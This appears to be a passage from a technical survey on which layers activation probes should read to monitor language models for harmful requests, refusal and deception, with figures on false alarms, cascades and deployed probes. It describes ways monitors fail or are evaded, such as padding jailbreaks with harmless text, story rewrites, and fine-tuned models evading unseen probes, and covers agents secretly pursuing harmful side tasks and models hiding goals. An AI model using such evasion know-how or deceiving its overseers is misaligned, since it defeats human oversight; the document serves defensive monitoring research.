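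A steering vector meant to strengthen refusal can weaken it. When Azizi and colleagues used a standard difference-of-means vector, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. Removing the sharp part of the vector raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. That part made up only about 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so two vectors can be almost identical and still have opposite effects on refusal.

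Steering can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, which refusal rates on harmful requests don't measure. The unsteered Qwen model refused 4% of harmless prompts from the XSTest collection. At a fairly low strength, the standard vector raised this to 16% and the corrected one to 11%. At twice that strength, the standard vector made the model fully refuse 53% of the prompts, compared with 6% for the corrected one.

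Side effects also grow with the length of the steering vector. Billa measured how much steering changed a model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts and found that the change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the vector's length. A layer that needs a very long vector may therefore be a bad choice even if steering there works.

Li and Kasneci steered each model at one chosen layer, so their results don't show whether some depths are safer than others. A layer sweep could test this by measuring compliance with harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and the behaviour the vector is meant to change at every layer.

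## Which layers should a monitor read?

A monitor needs a signal that a probe can read and that stays stable on new data. Unlike a steering vector, it doesn't need the model to act on the signal. A monitor is most useful against some jailbreaks where the model doesn't refuse but a probe can still detect the harm.

The alarm threshold must also work on new data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that detects when Beam, a model from Reflection AI, helps with cyberattacks. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. On other data, the same threshold flagged 0.6% of harmless coding sessions, 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations and 9.6% of harmless conversations from one data vendor.

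### Early, middle and late readers

The table compares monitors by the layer depth they read, based on the evidence about harm, refusal and deception. The boundaries between depth ranges are approximate and vary between models.

| Depth | What a probe can detect | What fools it |
|---|---|---|
| Early (first fifth) | Alarming words and topics | Harmless uses of those words, harmful requests in plain words, most lies |
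| Middle (about 0.4 to 0.7) | Words in context, conflict between an answer and what the model represents as true | Unfamiliar phrasing, kinds of lie missing from the training data |
| Late (last quarter) | All of this to some extent, plus the coming refusal or answer | Jailbreaks that suppress refusal, harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses |
| Several depths | Differences between layers, such as harm without refusal | Errors that all the layers share, quirks of the training data |

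Probes at every depth can learn the style of a dataset, so reading deeper layers does not make up for bad training data. The best layer for detecting lies also varies between datasets.

A monitor that reads late layers can look more effective than it is, because it may detect the model's coming refusal rather than the harm in the prompt. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and answers the other five. A monitor that detects refusal perfectly catches 95% of the harmful prompts, but none of the five that the model answers. A late probe trained to detect harm may avoid this problem, but only if its training data include harmful prompts that the model answered. Otherwise the model refused every harmful prompt in the data, and the probe can learn to detect either refusal or harm.

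### What stopping early saves

An early monitor can stop the model before it has run the remaining layers. If the monitor reads after $k$ of $L$ layers and blocks a share $b$ of prompts, it saves this share of all prompt processing:

$$\text{saving} = b\left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right).$$

Stopping after 8 of 32 layers saves 75% of the processing, but only on blocked prompts. If the monitor blocks 1% of prompts, the total saving is $0.01 \times 0.75$, or 0.75%. Blocking a prompt also saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but a monitor at the last layer saves that too.

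The saving matters only when a large share of the traffic is harmful. If the monitor blocks half of all prompts during an automated attack, stopping those prompts after layer 8 would save 37.5% of prompt processing. For ordinary traffic, a small gain in accuracy from a deeper layer is probably worth more than the computation saved.

The probe's arithmetic takes almost no compute at any depth, but waiting for its score can cause delays. Alfano and colleagues held back each generated token until the probe had scored it. When the model served 64 users and the probe shared one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

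*Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, separates probes that can stop a request from those that only observe. The first kind runs as part of generation and can act before the next token. The second kind runs separately and, if it falls behind, loses data instead of slowing the model down.

### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, the monitor detects a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

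$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

If an early monitor blocked everything it flagged, it would save 0.82% of prompt processing, almost all of it by turning away harmless users. Blocking the 90 harmful prompts it caught would save less than 0.07%. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% while it still detected 90% of harmful prompts.

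At the 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe detected 94.1% of harmful test conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the harmless ones resembled the coding sessions, about 14% of the probe's flags would be correct. At a stricter setting, it detected 80.2% of harmful conversations and flagged only three of 3,217 coding sessions. Under the same assumptions, about 47% of its flags would then be correct, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms.

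Long conversations make false alarms more likely if the monitor tests every step. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%. Alfano and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold on whole conversations.

### When to add a stronger check

A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The second check is usually a language model that reads the text, which takes far more compute than a probe. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead.

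Suppose a strong check detects 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The table compares four ways of using it on the same 100,000 prompts. In the last row, the probe has a looser threshold, so it detects 98% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Monitor | Harmful prompts caught (of 100) | Harmless prompts flagged | Prompts given the strong check |
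|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 999 | 0 |
| Strong check alone | 95 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Probe, then strong check | 86 | At most 100 | 1,089 |
| Looser probe, then strong check | 93 | At most 100 | 10,088 |

Combining the looser probe with the strong check catches almost as many harmful prompts as the strong check alone, and runs the strong check only a tenth as often. The numbers hold if the strong check detects 95% of the harmful prompts the probe passes on. The strong check can't recover prompts the probe missed, so the probe's threshold should be loose enough to catch nearly every harmful prompt.

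*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes the same reasoning for a deployed defence. A light first stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. Because a flag doesn't cause a refusal, the first stage can flag a higher proportion of traffic. The two-stage design, newer models and other improvements together cut computational overhead by a factor of 5.4 compared with an earlier classifier of similar robustness.

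The first stage in such a system doesn't have to read an early layer. A probe at layer 16 takes the same compute as one at layer 8, and the model runs both layers for nearly every prompt anyway. An early probe has an advantage if the strong check can start while the model processes the remaining layers, or if the system pauses flagged prompts and many of them are harmful. Otherwise, engineers can choose the layer that misses the fewest harmful prompts at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

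### Following harm through the layers

A monitor can also use how a signal changes with depth. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) introduces such a detector, HERALD. For every layer, HERALD computes a harm direction with the classical discriminant and takes its cosine similarity with the last token's vector, which gives one curve per prompt. A small classifier then uses seven properties of the curve, including its final value, how steadily it rises and the first layer where it crosses a threshold.

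The curve typically starts near zero and rises through the middle layers for harmful prompts, but stays flat or fluctuates for harmless ones. It crossed the threshold at about layer 7 for jailbreaks but about layer 19 for social stereotypes, so a monitor at layer 8 could miss some kinds of harm. As with other cosine curves, the rise doesn't prove that harm becomes easier to read.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tested HERALD on eight collections of prompts. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught, and average it over the harmful and harmless classes. The table compares different sets of layers with two baselines.

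| What the detector uses | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: classifier on the embedding layer | 79.0 | 81.7 | 84.7 |
| Baseline: all layers, random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Early third | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Middle third | 84.2 | 84.7 | 87.1 |
| Late third | 84.9 | 83.8 | 88.0 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Eight best layers | 85.9 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
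| All layers | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

The early third of the layers did worse than the embedding classifier on two of the three models, so it apparently added little to the information in the words. The middle and late thirds did clearly better. But using all the layers beat the best single layer by only 0.8 to 1.3 points, and eight layers did nearly as well as all of them. Random directions also did well, which suggests that many test prompts were easy to classify.

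Some of the claims for HERALD are stronger than its results. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that it beat all four separate safety classifiers on the jailbreak collection WildJailbreak with every model. Their results show this only with OLMo2-7B, where HERALD scored 98.4 and the best of the four scored 96.9. With the other three models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8. The value of the threshold-crossing layer is unclear. On Llama, adding it last raised the score by 0.2 points, while removing it from the full set lowered the score by 0.9.

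HERALD reads the last token, so an attacker can weaken it by adding harmless text after a jailbreak. With 200 added tokens, its score on Llama fell from 86.3 to 81.5. A variant that uses only the highest value on the curve fell less, from 85.9 to 83.8. HERALD also needs every layer, so it can't save computation by stopping early.

### Six layers for detecting deception

*Telling FIBS* tests whether larger probes and more varied training data can make deception detectors work on new kinds of lie. Its training set has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, half of them containing a statement that the model should know to be false. The probes read six layers, at relative depths of 0.3, 0.42, 0.55, 0.67, 0.8 and 0.9.

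Four designs combine these six layers. Two fit a separate linear probe or small MLP at each layer, using one token, and average the six scores. The third, EFC, joins the six vectors at each token and measures how their features vary together across tokens. The fourth, axial, is a small transformer that applies attention across both tokens and layers.

The main test used AI agents that had secretly been told to complete a harmful side task while working on a user's request. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes". In the SHADE-Arena test environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the BashArena environments, the scores were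 0.980 and 0.976.

These gaps are small, but the practical difference is larger. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, EFC caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps in the largest Qwen model than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, so a deployed monitor could do worse. Long episodes in BashArena also produced false alarms unless the inserted question was specific.

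The results don't isolate the benefit of reading several layers. On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where EFC and axial scored 0.98, the averaged MLPs 0.94 and the averaged linear probes 0.89. But EFC and axial may have done better because they read many tokens, while the averaged probes read one.

In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal, which was true for one model and false for the other. Without the models' written reasoning, a text monitor could not distinguish the two cases, but the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models trained to hide a goal, however, the axial probe's median AUROC was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 achieved by comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying. That comparison needs no probe, so it is a useful baseline for any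 deception monitor.

### Separating recognition from refusal

Sentinel, a method that Weng and colleagues developed from their work on attention and MLPs, uses two kinds of signal. A recognition score $P$ averages the outputs of harmfulness probes on selected attention updates, after putting them on a common scale. A decision score $D$ averages how much selected MLPs write toward refusal words:

$$P = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell \in A}\, \frac{s_\ell - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}, \qquad D = \operatorname*{mean}_{\ell \in B}\, u_\ell.$$

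Here $s_\ell$ is the probe's score at layer $\ell$, $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation on the training data, and $u_\ell$ is the MLP's change to the refusal score. The sets $A$ and $B$ contain the layers selected for attention and for MLPs.

Reading $P$ and $D$ together distinguishes different failures. Plainly harmful prompts that a model refuses are high in both. ReNeLLM jailbreaks are low in both, so the disguise seems to hide the harm from the model. PAIR jailbreaks keep a higher $P$ but have a weak $D$, which suggests that the model detects some harm without refusing. A monitor that used only the refusal signal, $D$, would miss both kinds of jailbreak, while one that used the recognition signal, $P$, would be more likely to catch PAIR jailbreaks.

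Sentinel adds reminders to prompts rather than blocking them. A classifier uses the individual layer readings behind the two scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. Weng and colleagues tested Sentinel on eight models without written reasoning, using jailbreaks that had previously worked, ordinary harmless prompts, and harmless prompts that the models had previously refused.

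| Method | Jailbreaks that worked | Ordinary prompts refused | Previously refused harmless prompts refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (separate classifier) | 26.6% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 40.1% |
| Safety reminder on every prompt | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| Recognition signals only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% | 38.1% |
| Decision signals only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
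| Both | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% | 30.3% |

Using both kinds of signal helped mainly with false refusals, which were 12 points lower than with decision signals alone. Successful jailbreaks fell by only 2 points, and Llama Guard 3 blocked more jailbreak attempts. The average gives all three error rates equal weight, so an operator who cares most about jailbreaks might prefer a different method. The error rates don't predict performance on ordinary traffic, because two of the three groups contain only prompts chosen because of earlier failures.

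### Which layers do deployed probes read?

Developers have started to use activation probes in products. Most of the layers they report are past the early part of the network or have no published comparison with other depths. The first evidence came from artificial cases. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported that linear probes on middle layers could detect, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger was about to do so.

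Anthropic reported on its alignment blog in 2025 that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Retraining the final layer as a detector worked better and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. The retrained layer can use the computation of all the earlier layers, but those layers must run first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* later combined linear probes with external classifiers, and according to *Telling FIBS*, those probes join the vectors from several layers.

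Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes the research behind probes that the company has deployed in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one layer in the middle of the model. With that layer fixed, the way the probes combined tokens greatly affected their performance on very long prompts, where the researchers had hidden a harmful request in large amounts of code.

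| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of the highest scores from several heads | 0.0% | 44.0% |

No choice of layer could make up for a poor method of combining scores. The plain average diluted the signal from the harmful request, and the sum of maximum scores caused many false alarms. The 10-token window largely avoided both problems.

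The window probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when prompted to classify them. The researchers therefore tried a cascade that accepts the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower overall error than either method alone, though the uncertainty was large. This error measure gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

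Alfano and colleagues' probe reads the vector entering layer 26 of Beam, counting from 0. They compared only layers 23, 26 and 30, so their search doesn't show how well a probe would work on early layers. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and the researchers trained it on labels for individual passages. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3, but it flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%).

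A monitor trained on passage labels scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests, while one trained on a single label per conversation scored 0.64 at the same layer (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect). The conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm. An operator who wants to interrupt an attack in progress therefore needs different training data from one who wants to review conversations afterwards.

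In a replay of attacks that had been tried on Beam, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when attacks the probe flagged were counted as blocked. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so attacks designed to evade it might succeed more often.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity and agents that investigate it. "Layer" here means a stage of monitoring, so the label doesn't indicate which layer of the network the probes read.

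### How to choose a layer

The evidence doesn't support one depth for every monitor, so engineers have to compare layers on their own task. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Decide what should raise an alarm and when. A monitor for harmful requests can read the end of the prompt, but one for harmful assistance or lies has to read the answer as well. The training set should include harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, so that the probe can't substitute refusal for harm.

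2. Fit the same kind of probe at depths spread over the whole network, for example every fourth layer, and compare them on a held-out dataset from different sources. Keep related conversations in the same split. A further dataset should stay untouched until the end, because the best of many layers partly wins by luck. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.90 and independent errors of 0.02, the best one would score about 0.94 on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

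3. Test each layer on paired prompts with similar words and different meanings, such as the questions about killing a Python process and killing a neighbour. If a probe does badly on the pairs, train a new one on other pairs to find out whether the fault lies in the layer or in the training data.

4. Compare every layer with a word-count classifier and a probe on the average token embedding. If layer 8 only matches these baselines, the monitor could use the text directly and would not need the model's internal vectors. For deception, the model's own answer to a direct question is another baseline.

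5. Set the threshold on harmless traffic that resembles real use, then compare how much harm each layer detects at that false-alarm rate. This takes a lot of harmless data. Even with no flags at all in 3,217 sessions, the true rate could be as high as 0.12%, which is above the 0.09% needed for half the flags to be correct in the earlier example. If several layers perform equally well, the earliest is a sensible choice. A combination of layers should have to beat the best single layer by enough to justify the extra complexity.

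6. Repeat the tests after any fine-tuning or change of chat template, and refit the probe or reset its threshold if necessary. Fine-tuning can change refusal while leaving harm readable, so a late reader may fail when a middle one still works. Neither is guaranteed to survive. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025* describes a finding that fine-tuned models can, when prompted, evade probes they have never encountered. The new check should therefore include attempts to evade the monitor as well as the original test prompts.
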